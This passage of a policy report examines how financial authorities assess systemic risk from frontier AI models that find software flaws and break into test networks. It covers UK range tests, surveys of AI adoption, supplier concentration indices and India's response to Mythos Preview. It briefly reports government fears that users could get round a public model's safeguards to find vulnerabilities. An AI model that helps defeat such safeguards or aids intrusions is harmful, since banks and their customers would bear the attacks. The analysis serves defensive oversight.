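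Critics have accused Anthropic of amplifying fear to draw attention to its products. Crisanto and colleagues cite a count in which Anthropic used "risk" 336 times and "vulnerability" 128 times in 2026, compared with 30 and 10 times for OpenAI. This is weak evidence for the accusation, since a company that has just found thousands of software flaws has an obvious reason to write about vulnerabilities.

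The suspicion was reasonable in April, because a company can profit from a reputation for building models too powerful to release, and outsiders could check only a small part of what Anthropic claimed. More than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched, so it could not safely publish the details.

Later tests have largely rebutted the charge where the models' abilities are concerned. AISI confirmed that Mythos Preview was better at multi-step attacks than any earlier model, and a competitor's model reached a similar level within weeks. AISI itself had underestimated how quickly models would improve. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected Zero Energy to hold out for much longer. Government testers do have an interest in alarming results, which make their work seem more important. But AISI also published GPT-5.6 Sol's failure and its own setup error, which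 a body trying to frighten people could have played down.

The doubts about actual harm are more persuasive. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In early November, NCSC head Richard Horne warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents, but experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

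Three weeks later, however, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026) names the European Commission among the victims. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave the attackers no new abilities.

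In tests, the best models find new routes into well-protected networks, but so far known attackers have not. This is only mildly reassuring for banks that do the basics well, because victims are more likely to notice an attack through a known weakness than one through an unknown flaw.

### From a test score to financial stability

An authority would have to accept several further claims to conclude from Zero Energy that frontier models threaten the financial system. AISI's tests support the first of these claims well but provide almost no support for the last ones.

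| Claim | Evidence by December 2026 | Missing data |
|---|---|---|
| A model can take over a hardened test network | Repeated success on Zero Energy | Results for other companies' models |
| It can do so while defenders are watching | Flaws found in live systems, the July breach | Controlled tests against a security team |
| Attackers will get such a model without safeguards | The past lag of open-weight models | Whether the lag holds for the newest models |
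| The model can break into a bank | Supervisors' findings of weak security at banks | Results from a range that imitates a bank |
| The attack stops a critical service | A simulated power plant, past outages | Tests of how quickly a bank could recover |
| The financial system cannot absorb the disruption | Hypothetical scenarios | Data on shared software and on customers' reactions |

Even where data exist, they may not represent banks. For instance, Crisanto and colleagues cite figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that in 2025 organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of critical vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier. Banks may repair a larger or smaller share than this average, and the flaws they leave open may be in unimportant systems.

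The overall risk depends heavily on the later claims, as an invented example shows. If the December results raised an authority's confidence in the first claim from 10% to nearly 100%, its estimate of the overall risk would become about ten times as high. But if the authority knew only that each of the other five claims had a probability between 10% and 50%, given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be between 0.001% and 3.1%. The highest estimate is more than 3,000 times the lowest. A better model therefore raises the estimated risk, but more tests like Zero Energy would do little to narrow this range.

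In July, the ESRB called frontier models a source of systemic risk. It acknowledged that data on their real-world use were limited, and the AISI test it cited, The Last Ones, had weak defences. The December results provide much stronger evidence for the first part of the ESRB's argument, but not for the later parts about how banks and markets would respond.

The ESRB was nevertheless right to act before those data existed, since only a crisis would provide conclusive evidence for the last claim. Some of the other gaps would be much easier to fill. For example, AISI could add a security team to a cyber range that simulates a bank and its payment systems, and measure how often the models succeed before the defenders stop them. Central banks could help design the range, because they know which services the bank would have to keep running.

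## How authorities measure AI use and dependence on technology providers

Tests such as Zero Energy measure what a model can do to a network. To judge the harm to the financial system, authorities also need to know which firms use AI, what they use it for and which suppliers they share. They combine information from industry surveys, questions to individual firms, registers of contracts, incident reports and market data.

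Most of this measurement is recent. For *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board asked its members in early 2025 how they tracked AI. It received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on AI adoption, but fewer than half did so every year, and none did so more often. They also defined AI differently, which makes it hard to compare figures across countries.

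### Industry surveys

In an industry survey, firms report their own use of AI and the authority adds up the answers. The FSB considers the British surveys among the richest public sources of this kind. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published the fourth, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. The survey was voluntary, and firms had until 31 July to respond, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026).

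DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies that took part used AI. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, made up 56% of the systems they reported. Operations and IT was the largest area of use, at about 31% of systems.

Only 105 firms completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about AI agents. Of these, 80% had agents and another 14% planned to introduce them within a year. Agents for office work and coding were the most common. Firms used agents mainly to support human decisions, though some agents could act on their own within fixed rules, and 22% of firms had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Fewer firms (16%) had automated messages to customers, though the share rises to 34% when firms that planned them are included. As with trading,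 no more than 9% expected in the coming year to let agents start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

The 2% of firms with broadly autonomous agents amount to about two companies. The percentage isn't weighted by firm size, so these could be two of the country's largest banks or two small brokers.

The table compares the survey with the previous one, using figures from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024), the news site Finextra and DIGIT.

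| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms taking part | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |
| Highly material AI systems from outside suppliers | 35% | 53% |
| Three largest providers' share of cloud services | 73% | 79% |

The regulators warn against comparing the editions too directly, because the respondents and the scope of the survey changed. The 2026 figure for cloud services also includes other computing. The figures for fully autonomous decisions are measured differently in the two years. The 2024 figure is 2% of AI uses, according to Finextra, while the 2026 figure is 2% of firms, so autonomy may well have increased.

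Voluntary surveys can also attract more responses from firms that use AI than from firms that don't. Suppose a country has 1,000 financial firms and 600 of them use AI. If 28% of the users and 7% of the others respond, the authority gets 168 answers from users and 28 from non-users. AI users would then make up 86% of respondents, compared with 60% of all firms in the country. The bias in the British survey may be much smaller, and the regulators present their results as evidence only about the firms that took part.

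The figures on outside suppliers are more worrying than the rise in adoption. In 2024, suppliers provided about a third of all AI systems and about a third of those that firms rated highly material to their business, so a supplier's system was about as likely to be highly material as one built in-house. By 2026, a supplier's system was about 1.8 times as likely to be highly material as an in-house one. Because each comparison is between systems in the same survey, it depends less on which firms responded, but it still relies on their own judgement of what is material.

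Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about security, according to 凤凰网. Although 94% had company-wide AI policies or standards, only about half reported monitoring their systems continuously, testing them for data leaks or reviewing them periodically.

The survey also asked about risks to the whole system. According to DIGIT, 57% of respondents considered the current risk of large-scale AI-related cyberattacks high or severe, and 80% expected it to be at that level in the next one to three years. The survey closed almost four months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, so news about the model may have influenced the answers, but it cannot fully explain them. In 2024, firms had already ranked cybersecurity as the main systemic risk from AI, ahead of dependence on critical suppliers. These figures measure how worried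 firms are, and most firms have no better evidence than the authorities on how likely such an attack is.

In Switzerland, a survey by the supervisor FINMA found in 2024 that over 90% of respondents that used AI were using chatbots from AI companies, according to the FSB. Many smaller Swiss institutions relied on suppliers for all their AI applications. Worldwide, 81% of firms surveyed for Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* were adopting AI to some degree. In the same study, 40% of industry respondents had reached an advanced stage of adoption, compared with 20% of regulators. Many regulators therefore have less experience using AI than the firms they supervise.

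### Supervisors' questions to firms

A supervisor can ask a bank for its list of AI models, its contracts and its test results, and then question the staff responsible. This gives a much more detailed picture than a survey and lets the supervisor check the answers. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority planned to raise AI in its regular discussions with firms in 2026, according to Financial Institutions News. Together with the Financial Conduct Authority, it also runs an AI Consortium with the industry, which has been working on the risk of relying on a few model suppliers.

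Over a third of the supervisors that responded to the FSB had some form of AI reporting in place. Others relied on meetings, workshops or reviews of particular topics. The results are often hard to combine because firms describe the same thing differently. For instance, some banks that adapt a supplier's model report it as a third-party model, while others report it as their own. If ten banks adapt the same model and four report it as their own, the supervisor will count six dependent banks, even though a flaw in the original model could affect all ten.

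Authorities also depend on firms to decide which AI services are critical. A bank can usually tell whether its fraud checks would stop without a certain model, but it knows much less about whether its competitors would be disrupted at the same time. Only an authority can combine firms' answers to find this out, and the FSB found that few authorities were assessing how critical AI services are.

Many authorities prefer technology-neutral rules, which treat AI like any other software. This saves firms from filling in a separate form for each new technology, but a general question about outsourcing may not reveal whether the outsourced service uses AI.

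### Registers of technology contracts

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect on 17 January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services. Each entry identifies the supplier and the service, and shows whether the service supports a critical or important function. Authorities can combine the registers to see how many banks depend on the same supplier.

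The register has gaps because it is based on contracts. For example, a bank might buy a program that answers customers' questions, which the vendor built on an AI developer's model. The model runs on a cloud company's computers, and the program also contains a free software library maintained by volunteers.

- The vendor appears in the register, since the bank has a contract with it.
- The AI developer and the cloud company are the vendor's suppliers. The bank has to list subcontractors behind its critical services, but it may not consider this service critical, or the vendor may not tell it about all of them.
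- The library, like Log4j, does not appear, because nobody signed a contract for it.

A bank that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers may have no contract to register. The FSB points out that pre-trained models often come without a formal contract but still expose firms to the risks of depending on someone else's work.

Some financial firms do not have to keep a register, so the ESRB cautions against relying on the registers for a complete view of the system. The gap may matter little if each exempt firm is small and they use different suppliers. But if several hundred of them use the same payment software, one attack could hit them all, and the registers would not have shown their shared dependence.

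Even so, a register has a great advantage over a voluntary survey because firms within its scope cannot opt out and must list even the dependencies they would rather not disclose.

### Designating critical providers

The EU uses the registers to decide which technology companies to oversee directly. The banking, insurance and markets authorities first collected the data from the registers and then assessed how critical each provider was, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. DORA sets four criteria:

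1. how badly a large failure at the provider would affect financial services
2. how important the firms that depend on it are to the system
3. how far firms rely on it for critical or important functions
4. how easily they could replace it

On 18 November 2025 the EU authorities designated 19 companies. The Stack lists the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, consultancies such as Accenture, data centre operators such as Equinix, and suppliers of financial data such as Bloomberg. Pinsent Masons' *Tech providers designated for DORA regulation* also names the telecoms company Orange and the Japanese company NTT. The authorities can demand information from designated providers, inspect them and recommend changes.

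No company that mainly develops AI models was on the list. Google and Microsoft develop AI, but they also sell the cloud services that much of the financial sector runs on. Many banks use other developers' models through such a cloud service, so their contract may be with the cloud company. Banks were also using generative AI for few critical functions when the authorities collected the data. If the EU follows the British trend towards using outside suppliers for important systems, an AI developer could qualify later.

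In Britain, the Treasury can designate a technology provider as a "critical third party", after consulting the financial regulators, if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The regulators can then set rules for those services. The rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any providers.

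Both regimes concern the services that financial firms buy, so the developer of a dangerous hacking model could avoid designation if no important bank relied on it. Designation also does little to reduce the risk of losing access, because a foreign government could still order a designated company to cut off its European customers.

### A worked example of hidden concentration

Suppose four vendors sell claims software to 100 insurers, with market shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%. A common measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares:

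40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

The index is 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero for a market with many tiny vendors. Dividing it by 10,000 gives roughly the chance that two insurers picked at random use the same vendor, which here is 30%.

Now suppose that the two smallest vendors run their software on the largest vendor's AI model. If the model fails, the customers of all three lose their claims software, so for this purpose the three vendors count as one with a 70% share:

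70² + 30² = 4,900 + 900 = 5,800

The chance that two insurers depend on the same model is about 58%, almost twice the chance that they share a vendor. The insurers' own contracts have not changed, so an authority that counted only direct suppliers would still calculate 3,000 and conclude that the market had four independent vendors.

The lower figure is right for some failures, such as a bug in the smallest vendor's own code, which would affect only its 10 customers. But a market with diverse applications can still depend on one model or one chipmaker, so an authority needs a separate index for each layer of the supply chain. The FSB divides the supply chain into chips, computing infrastructure, training data, pre-trained models and applications.

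The British survey reports the share of the three largest providers, which is a cruder measure. In the invented market, that share would rise only from 90% to 100%. The survey's 79% for cloud and computing could mean a Herfindahl index anywhere from about 2,080, if the three providers are equally large, to 6,240, if one of them has almost the whole 79%. The survey's share is also based on the number of relationships, so a bank's small trial project may count as much as the system that runs its payments.

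The trend was steeper for AI models. The three most-used providers accounted for 18% of those that British firms named in 2022 and 44% in 2024. Neither the shares nor the index measures how long customers would need to switch. An index of 5,800 would exaggerate the danger if the vendors in the example could move to another model within an hour. But if switching took six months, even a less concentrated market would do little to help an insurer that depended on the failed model.

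### Incident reports

Banks must report serious failures and cyberattacks to their supervisors, usually giving the time, the services affected and the suspected cause. Unlike surveys and registers, these reports describe actual failures. If ten banks report problems with the same supplier on the same morning, the authority learns of a shared exposure it may have missed.

Through incident reports, an authority learns about banks' dependence on a provider only after something has gone wrong, and minor failures may fall below the reporting threshold. Suppose an AI model stops working for 40 minutes and 30 banks lose a customer service tool. If none of them considers this serious, the authority receives no reports and doesn't find out that all 30 depend on the same model.

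Authorities also find it hard to establish what part AI played in an incident. A bank may report a cloud outage without mentioning that an AI model was running on the service, and an attacker's use of AI may leave no trace. Many authorities collect cyber incident reports that include some AI-related cases, but have difficulty separating these from the rest. FIRE, the FSB's common format for reporting incidents, would help authorities in different countries combine their data, but victims can't report which tools an attacker used if they don't know.

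### Market and public data

Authorities also use data that others have already collected, which adds no reporting burden for firms. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI to produce goods or services and whether they expect to within six months. According to the FSB, securities and investment firms used AI more often than lenders and insurers, though lenders' use rose sharply in 2025. The survey shows changes sooner than any financial authority's own data, but its coverage of the largest financial firms, which matter most to the financial system, is uneven.

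Patents are a weaker guide to AI use because banks can use AI without patenting it. The largest US banks filed more than 1,400 AI-related patent applications in ten years, but the share of their applications that concerned AI levelled off in the last three, while generative AI was spreading through the industry. Banks may have bought AI from suppliers instead of inventing it. Job advertisements and company reports can also mislead, since firms may exaggerate their use of AI to impress investors or hide it from competitors.

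Outages offer another way to measure whether investors rely on AI. In a working paper that the FSB cites, Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices changed during ChatGPT outages, so some investors probably rely on it. This is better evidence than a correlation between AI adoption and volatility, because investors do not choose when ChatGPT fails. But outages might be more likely on busy news days, when the news would also affect trading. The method also cannot identify the investors or show whether the chatbot makes them trade in the same direction, which is the main question for an authority worried about herding.

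### The Financial Stability Board's indicators

The FSB proposed many indicators to help authorities make better use of these sources. Direct indicators measure a danger itself, such as the number of critical services that depend on one provider. Proxy indicators, such as patents, give only indirect evidence. The table gives examples and the main difficulty with each.

| What authorities want to know | Proposed indicators | Main difficulty |
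|---|---|---|
| How much AI comes from outside | Share of AI applications from suppliers or built on pre-trained models | Firms classify adapted models differently |
| Whether it is critical | Number of critical AI services, suppliers named in recovery plans | Authorities rely on firms' own judgement |
| How concentrated supply is | Critical services per provider, market shares in models, chips and cloud services | Suppliers' suppliers are hard to trace |
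| Whether firms could switch | Cost and time of switching, number of competing providers | Few authorities examine this in depth |
| Whether firms might trade alike | Number of firms using the same model or data, autonomy of trading systems | No direct measure exists |
| How AI affects cyber risk | AI-related attacks, incidents at AI suppliers, use of AI in defence | AI's role in an incident is often unclear |

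The time needed to switch suppliers is probably the most useful of these measures for judging dependence, because it determines how long an outage at a supplier would harm its customers. It is also one of the hardest to obtain, because a bank can't know whether its estimate is realistic until it tries to replace a model, and in a crisis the supplier's other customers would be looking for replacements too.

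Counting the firms that use the same model could lead authorities to underestimate the risk of herding, because Ross and colleagues' results suggest that funds might all sell together even if their models come from ten different suppliers.

The FSB suggested shorter surveys, more sharing of data between authorities and adding questions on AI to existing reports. Short surveys seem worth trying because one authority credited its very high response rate to simple questions that firms with little to report could answer quickly. However, a short survey can establish whether a bank uses an outside model, but not what would happen if the model failed.

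In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (2026) followed up with a consultation on 12 sound practices for firms that adopt AI. The first four concern governance, the next six the development and use of AI, and the last two cyber, technology and supplier risks, according to RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*. Firms that know their suppliers better can give authorities better information about them. But the practices are advice on managing AI and do not give authorities a common set of data on which firms depend on which suppliers.

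### Why adoption does not measure harm

Data on AI adoption are most useful for judging the risk that a shared AI supplier fails or that many firms' models behave similarly. They are much less useful for judging the risk of outside attacks. Suppose one bank uses AI in 60 parts of its business and installs critical patches within a day, while another uses no AI and takes 30 days. The second bank leaves each critical flaw open at least 30 times as long, but a survey of AI use would make the first look riskier.

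Using more AI can make a bank safer, for example if the bank uses a model to find flaws in its own software. It can also give attackers new ways in, such as through an agent with access to customer accounts. An adoption rate of 86% includes both kinds of use, so a later increase could mean either more risk or less.

To measure exposure to AI-assisted attacks, an authority would have to look at ordinary technology: how quickly firms install patches, how many run the same components, and how long they need to restore a payment service. Some of this information is in supervisors' inspection files, but little is in surveys of AI use.

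## Judging the risk before domestic banks can use the model

In most countries, financial authorities had to judge the risk from Mythos Preview before they or their banks could try it. In India, the central bank consulted foreign regulators, and the national payments operator asked for access. Indian banks had until the end of June to report their weaknesses, whether or not anyone in the country had used the model.

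### India's search for information

Payment companies were among the first to react. By 17 April, ten days after the announcement, One97 Communications, Razorpay and Pine Labs had asked Anthropic to let them use the model to search their own systems for flaws, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026).

The Reserve Bank of India, which is both central bank and banking supervisor, consulted its counterparts abroad. On 22 April, Reuters' *India's central bank in talks with global regulators, banks to review Mythos* cited unnamed sources who said that its officials had spent the past fortnight consulting the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England in particular, and were also talking to Indian lenders and government officials. Their preliminary view was that Mythos could speed up the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. Regulators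 elsewhere had reached the same view, but their agreement is weak confirmation because the regulators were talking to one another and relying on the same few sources.

The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) tried to get early access to the model together with a few banks. NPCI runs the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which people use to send money between bank accounts by phone. A flaw in UPI could affect every connected bank, so one test of UPI might reveal more about systemic risk than separate tests at a dozen banks.

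Reuters reported two obstacles. The model ran on tightly controlled servers in the United States, and since 2018 the Reserve Bank has required payment system providers to store complete transaction data only on servers in India. A test that sent real payment records to Anthropic could break this rule.

The data rule was less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a model can look for flaws using the program's code or a working copy of the system, and NPCI could fill such a copy with invented customers. But code and network plans are also sensitive, since an attacker who stole them would know where to look for weaknesses. *Assess Mythos Threat By June 30* (Kawale and Panda, 2026) reports that financial technology companies were weighing this danger in June.

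On 23 April the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, discussed the risks with bank heads and officials from the Reserve Bank and the IT ministry, according to *Mythos threat* (Surabhi, 2026). Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos AI Triggers Bank Security Alarm, FM Sitharaman Steps In* reports that NPCI and CERT-In, the government's cyber emergency team, also took part. According to EnterpriseAM, the Indian Banks' Association was assigned to prepare a common response, and the authorities began work on a system for sharing threat information in real time.

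Then, on 1 May, the trade publication Regulation Asia reported that India had barred its banks from using Mythos because of security fears, while it negotiated with the United States for equitable access. This is hard to reconcile with NPCI's request unless the bar was temporary, as later events suggest. By 5 June the Reserve Bank's deputy governor, Swaminathan J, was discussing how to use the model once the opportunity arose, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI Says It is Prepared for Cybersecurity Threats from Mythos AI*. The bar looks like a way to stop banks from acting on their own during the negotiations. It had little effect on them at the time, since Anthropic had not yet offered them the model.

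### Two kinds of exposure

A model can put a bank at risk because the bank uses it or because someone else could use it to attack the bank. A bank that uses a model may leak data to the supplier, rely on wrong answers or lose an important service when the supplier fails. The bank can avoid these problems by not using the model, but it would still be exposed to attacks, because an attacker in another country needs only a capable model and a route into the bank's systems.

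Criminals can also gain access to a model before banks do. If they obtain a model like Mythos in August and a supervisor approves it for a bank's use in November, the bank will have been exposed to attacks for three months before it can use the model. In one of the hypothetical scenarios published by the ESRB, no institution in the EU has authorised access to frontier models, while criminals can buy versions of them, possibly limited ones, on the dark web. Waiting until domestic banks adopt a model before assessing its risk therefore does not protect them, and barring its use may help attackers if this denies banks a good defensive tool.

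Indian officials did not always distinguish between banks' access to the model and their exposure to attacks that use it. *Here's what DFS Secretary Nagaraju says about banks' preparedness* (Kelkar, 2026) reports that in May M. Nagaraju, the senior civil servant responsible for financial services, hoped banks were well prepared in case Mythos was released in India. A release in India would have affected whether banks could use the model themselves, but attackers abroad did not need one. Nagaraju also urged banks to test their resilience constantly, which was good advice whether or not Mythos was released there.

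The Reserve Bank's advisory to commercial banks, issued on 27 April, clearly separates defending against attackers who use AI from managing the AI that banks use themselves. KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026) lists six clauses on the first and thirteen on the second. Payment companies that are not banks received a similar advisory five weeks later, on 1 June. The delay is hard to justify, since attackers could use the same flaws against either group.

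In late June the central bank also proposed rules that would require banks to keep inventories of their models and manage the risks under a board-approved policy, according to Reuters' *RBI proposes guidelines for banks to manage AI risks* (2026). A bank could follow all of them and still have a flaw in its website that lets an intruder in.

### How access changed

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview through a restricted programme called Project Glasswing. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the launch partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Nvidia and the bank JPMorgan Chase. More than 50 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. The table follows the timeline in their paper and adds what each change meant for a bank in India.

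| Date in 2026 | What changed | Position of an Indian bank |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Project Glasswing begins, mainly with US organisations | No access to Mythos |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to the public | Can use a comparable model with safeguards |
| 2 June | Glasswing adds about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including India | Could get Mythos if Anthropic selects it |
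| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 publicly and Mythos 5 to selected defenders | Can use Fable 5, and Mythos 5 if selected |
| 12 June | A US export directive cuts off foreign users | Loses both models |
| 1 July | The US government lifts the restriction | Can use Fable 5 again, and Mythos 5 if selected |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards in some areas. The US government issued its directive because it feared that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software flaws. According to the ESRB, the directive applied to foreigners, but Anthropic suspended the models for all customers to make sure it complied. Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) reports that more than 100 trusted US companies and institutions had Mythos 5 back within two weeks. Foreign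 users had to wait until Anthropic added a safeguard against the problem and the government lifted the restriction.

In November, Anthropic followed Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.2 and a new public model, Fable 5.2. Indian banks could therefore use a far more capable public model than in April. Access to the versions with fewer safeguards had so far depended on Anthropic's approval and on US policy, which had changed suddenly in June.

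### The risk of losing access

Access risk is the risk that a company or foreign government withholds or withdraws an AI model. Withdrawal can do more damage, because a bank may already rely on the model. Suppose a bank used Mythos 5 to check every software change and had moved the staff who used to do this to other work. When the model was restricted on 12 June, the bank would have had to release unchecked changes or stop changing its software, and it could not have known that the restriction would last only 19 days.

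Crisanto and colleagues call this danger "sovereign access risk", and Australia's prudential supervisor has also raised it. A policy decision affecting one provider can disrupt firms in many countries at once. Contracts offer little protection, because a supplier cannot promise to keep serving a customer if the supplier's government forbids it.

European authorities had a similar complaint. The ESRB says that access went mainly to US institutions at first, then to a few other jurisdictions outside the EU, then to some EU countries, and that the EU finally lost access again. Crisanto and colleagues list seven of the 27 EU members among the countries in the June expansion. The ESRB fears that governments could use access as leverage, and that frontier models could come under lasting export controls, as encryption once did. It also warns that a persistent lack of defensive tools could make investors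 trust European finance less and raise its funding costs.

There is a good argument for starting with the American technology companies. Microsoft, Google and Apple maintain software used worldwide, so their patches also protect banks in Mumbai or Madrid that install them. The argument is weaker for banks, since JPMorgan could check its own systems while foreign competitors waited. It does not work for software used mainly in one country, such as the programs behind UPI, which the American partners had little reason to examine.

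GPT-5.5 made the inequality less serious than it looked. It performed about as well as Mythos Preview in British tests, and anyone could use it from the day after Reuters reported NPCI's difficulties. Its safeguards may have blocked some legitimate security work, but an OpenAI programme relaxed them for defenders whose identity the company had verified.

Using a second American supplier protects a bank from one company's decisions, but not from the US government's. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners it had chosen, and told the government who they were. An open-weight model on a bank's own computers is safer in this respect because nobody else can switch it off, although the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones.

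### The gap assessments and what followed

The Reserve Bank told banks and other regulated firms to complete a "gap assessment" by the end of June, comparing their defences with what the new threat required. Each firm's board had to approve the assessment, and the firm had to draw up an action plan with deadlines. People familiar with the exercise told Kawale and Panda that it included tests with AI tools and a search for existing vulnerabilities. The June deadline was four months before the ECB's deadline for euro-area banks' action plans.

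The export directive overlapped with the last 18 days of this exercise. Even an Indian firm that Anthropic had admitted on 2 June would have lost access to the newest models on 12 June and regained it the day after the deadline. In mid-June at least one financial technology company was still waiting for Anthropic's approval, and many firms therefore had to rely on public models.

The deputy governor said in early June that the Reserve Bank was fully prepared for threats of this kind. This was premature as a judgement about the financial system, because banks still had almost four weeks to identify gaps in their defences.

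An industry executive told Kawale and Panda that UPI's operators patch flaws routinely and that only approved members can connect to it. Restricted membership keeps outsiders off the network, but it helps less if an intruder takes over a member bank's systems and enters through them.

The Reserve Bank of India published its own judgement on 30 June, the day the assessments were due, so it is unlikely to have drawn on all of them. Its *Regulatory Initiatives in the Financial Sector* (2026), a chapter of its half-yearly stability report, treats frontier models mainly as an operational risk to individual institutions, such as service disruptions, data breaches and lost customer confidence. It adds that they may create systemic risk where firms share vulnerabilities or depend on a few providers. The Reserve Bank is more cautious than the ESRB, which describes the models as a source of systemic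 risk, but both authorities worry about shared technology.

The highlights in the Reserve Bank of India's press release, *RBI releases the Financial Stability Report, June 2026* (2026), describe a resilient financial system with strong banks but do not mention AI or cyber risk. They are a fair summary of the banks' balance sheets. Bad loans had fallen to 1.8% of lending, the lowest share in decades, according to Economic Laws Practice's *Financial Stability Report June 2026* (2026). But a bank with excellent loans can still lose its payment system to an intruder. In a newspaper column that month, *The new cybersecurity imperative*, deputy governor Swaminathan (2026) argues that a bank's protection against cyber threats has become as important as capital, liquidity, asset quality and profitability.

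Respondents to a survey for the stability report rated attacks using AI as the most important near-term challenge. Outlook Business' *AI-enabled cyber attacks emerge as most important near-term challenge* reports that firms had improved how they report serious incidents to boards and regulators, but needed to do more on staff training and preserving evidence after an attack. Most banks and non-bank lenders were confident in their own resilience, according to Economic Laws Practice. Their confidence is weak evidence of resilience, since a firm that is poor at investigating attacks may not know how far earlier intruders got.

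The survey also found heavy reliance on outside companies for cloud services, security monitoring and incident response, which could matter a great deal in a widespread attack. If 30 banks hire the same specialist to help them recover, and it has enough staff for only five, the other 25 will have to wait.

In July the governor, Sanjay Malhotra, urged the heads of banks to adopt AI and strengthen their cybersecurity, according to *RBI urges banks to use AI, strengthen cybersecurity* (Mirza, 2026). This was a large shift in emphasis from the ban reported in May. By the end of June, a group of ministries and regulators had reached an advanced stage of drafting a national cybersecurity strategy for the financial sector, which they had been preparing since August 2025.

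In August, Lalitagauri Kulkarni of the Gokhale Institute of Politics and Economics called in Business Standard for India to build its own capacity to assess frontier models. An Indian institute could test public and open-weight models on a copy of UPI, which no foreign institute is likely to do. Like Britain's AI Security Institute, it would still need developers' cooperation to test restricted models.

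### Substitutes for direct testing

Authorities without a model have several other sources of evidence, and India used most of them.

Foreign regulators and banks can share what they find, which helps most with software that banks in several countries use. If an American bank finds a flaw in a database program that Indian banks also run, it can warn them so that they don't have to find it themselves. But the finder may have to keep the flaw secret until a patch exists, as Anthropic did in April with nearly all of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, and this secrecy made the most useful findings the hardest to share. Results from a bank in New York are also of little help in assessing programs that only Indian banks use.

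Banks can also test themselves with models they are allowed to use. Kartik Shinde of the consultancy EY India told Kawale and Panda that banks could start by using any capable frontier model to test their internet-facing systems. A bank can repair any confirmed flaw, whichever model found it. A test that finds no flaws is much less informative, because a stronger model might find some that the weaker one missed.

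A bank can get a rough idea of what is left by using two models. Suppose one finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, of which ten are on both lists. The second model found half of the flaws on the first model's list. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

in total. The two models have found 25 different ones, so about five remain. The calculation assumes that the models search independently. In practice both will probably find the easy flaws and miss the difficult ones, so five is likely to be too low.

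Authorities can learn early what a new model can do from its developer's reports. Crisanto and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of more than 10,000 serious flaws found with Mythos Preview. They also report that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found around 2,000 bugs with it, about 400 of them serious. Such figures can convince an authority that widely used software needs urgent repair, but they don't show how often an attack on a bank would succeed, and the developer chooses what to publish.

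Supervisors can review basic controls without access to the model. Under the Indian advisory, as KPMG describes it, banks should keep an up-to-date list of their systems and the software components in them, patch critical systems faster and rehearse for breaches. A review might show that one bank needs an hour to find every system containing a faulty component, while another needs two weeks. The second bank is in more danger from any attacker, with or without Mythos. But such a review cannot find unknown flaws, and banks that assess themselves may rate their controls too highly. A board's approval does little to correct this unless someone checks the answers.

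### A range of possible losses

An invented example shows what these substitutes can add. Suppose a supervisor thinks that a bank has a 40% chance of facing one serious AI-assisted attack in the next year, and that a successful attack would cost it $500 million. Without access to the model, the supervisor knows only that the attack would succeed between 2% and 20% of the time. The expected loss for the year is the product of the three numbers:

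- at a 2% success rate, 0.4 × 0.02 × $500 million = $4 million
- at a 20% success rate, 0.4 × 0.20 × $500 million = $40 million

The bank would suffer a successful attack about once in 125 years at the lower success rate and once in 12 or 13 years at the higher one. All of this uncertainty comes from the success rate, so evidence about anything else can raise or lower both frequencies, but the higher would still be about ten times the lower.

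| New evidence | What changes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $4–40 million |
| Foreign regulators report more attacks | Chance of an attack rises to 60% | $6–60 million |
| A review of controls leads to repairs | Success rate halves, to 1–10% | $2–20 million |
| A weaker public model breaks in 8% of the time | Success rate is at least 8% | $16–40 million |
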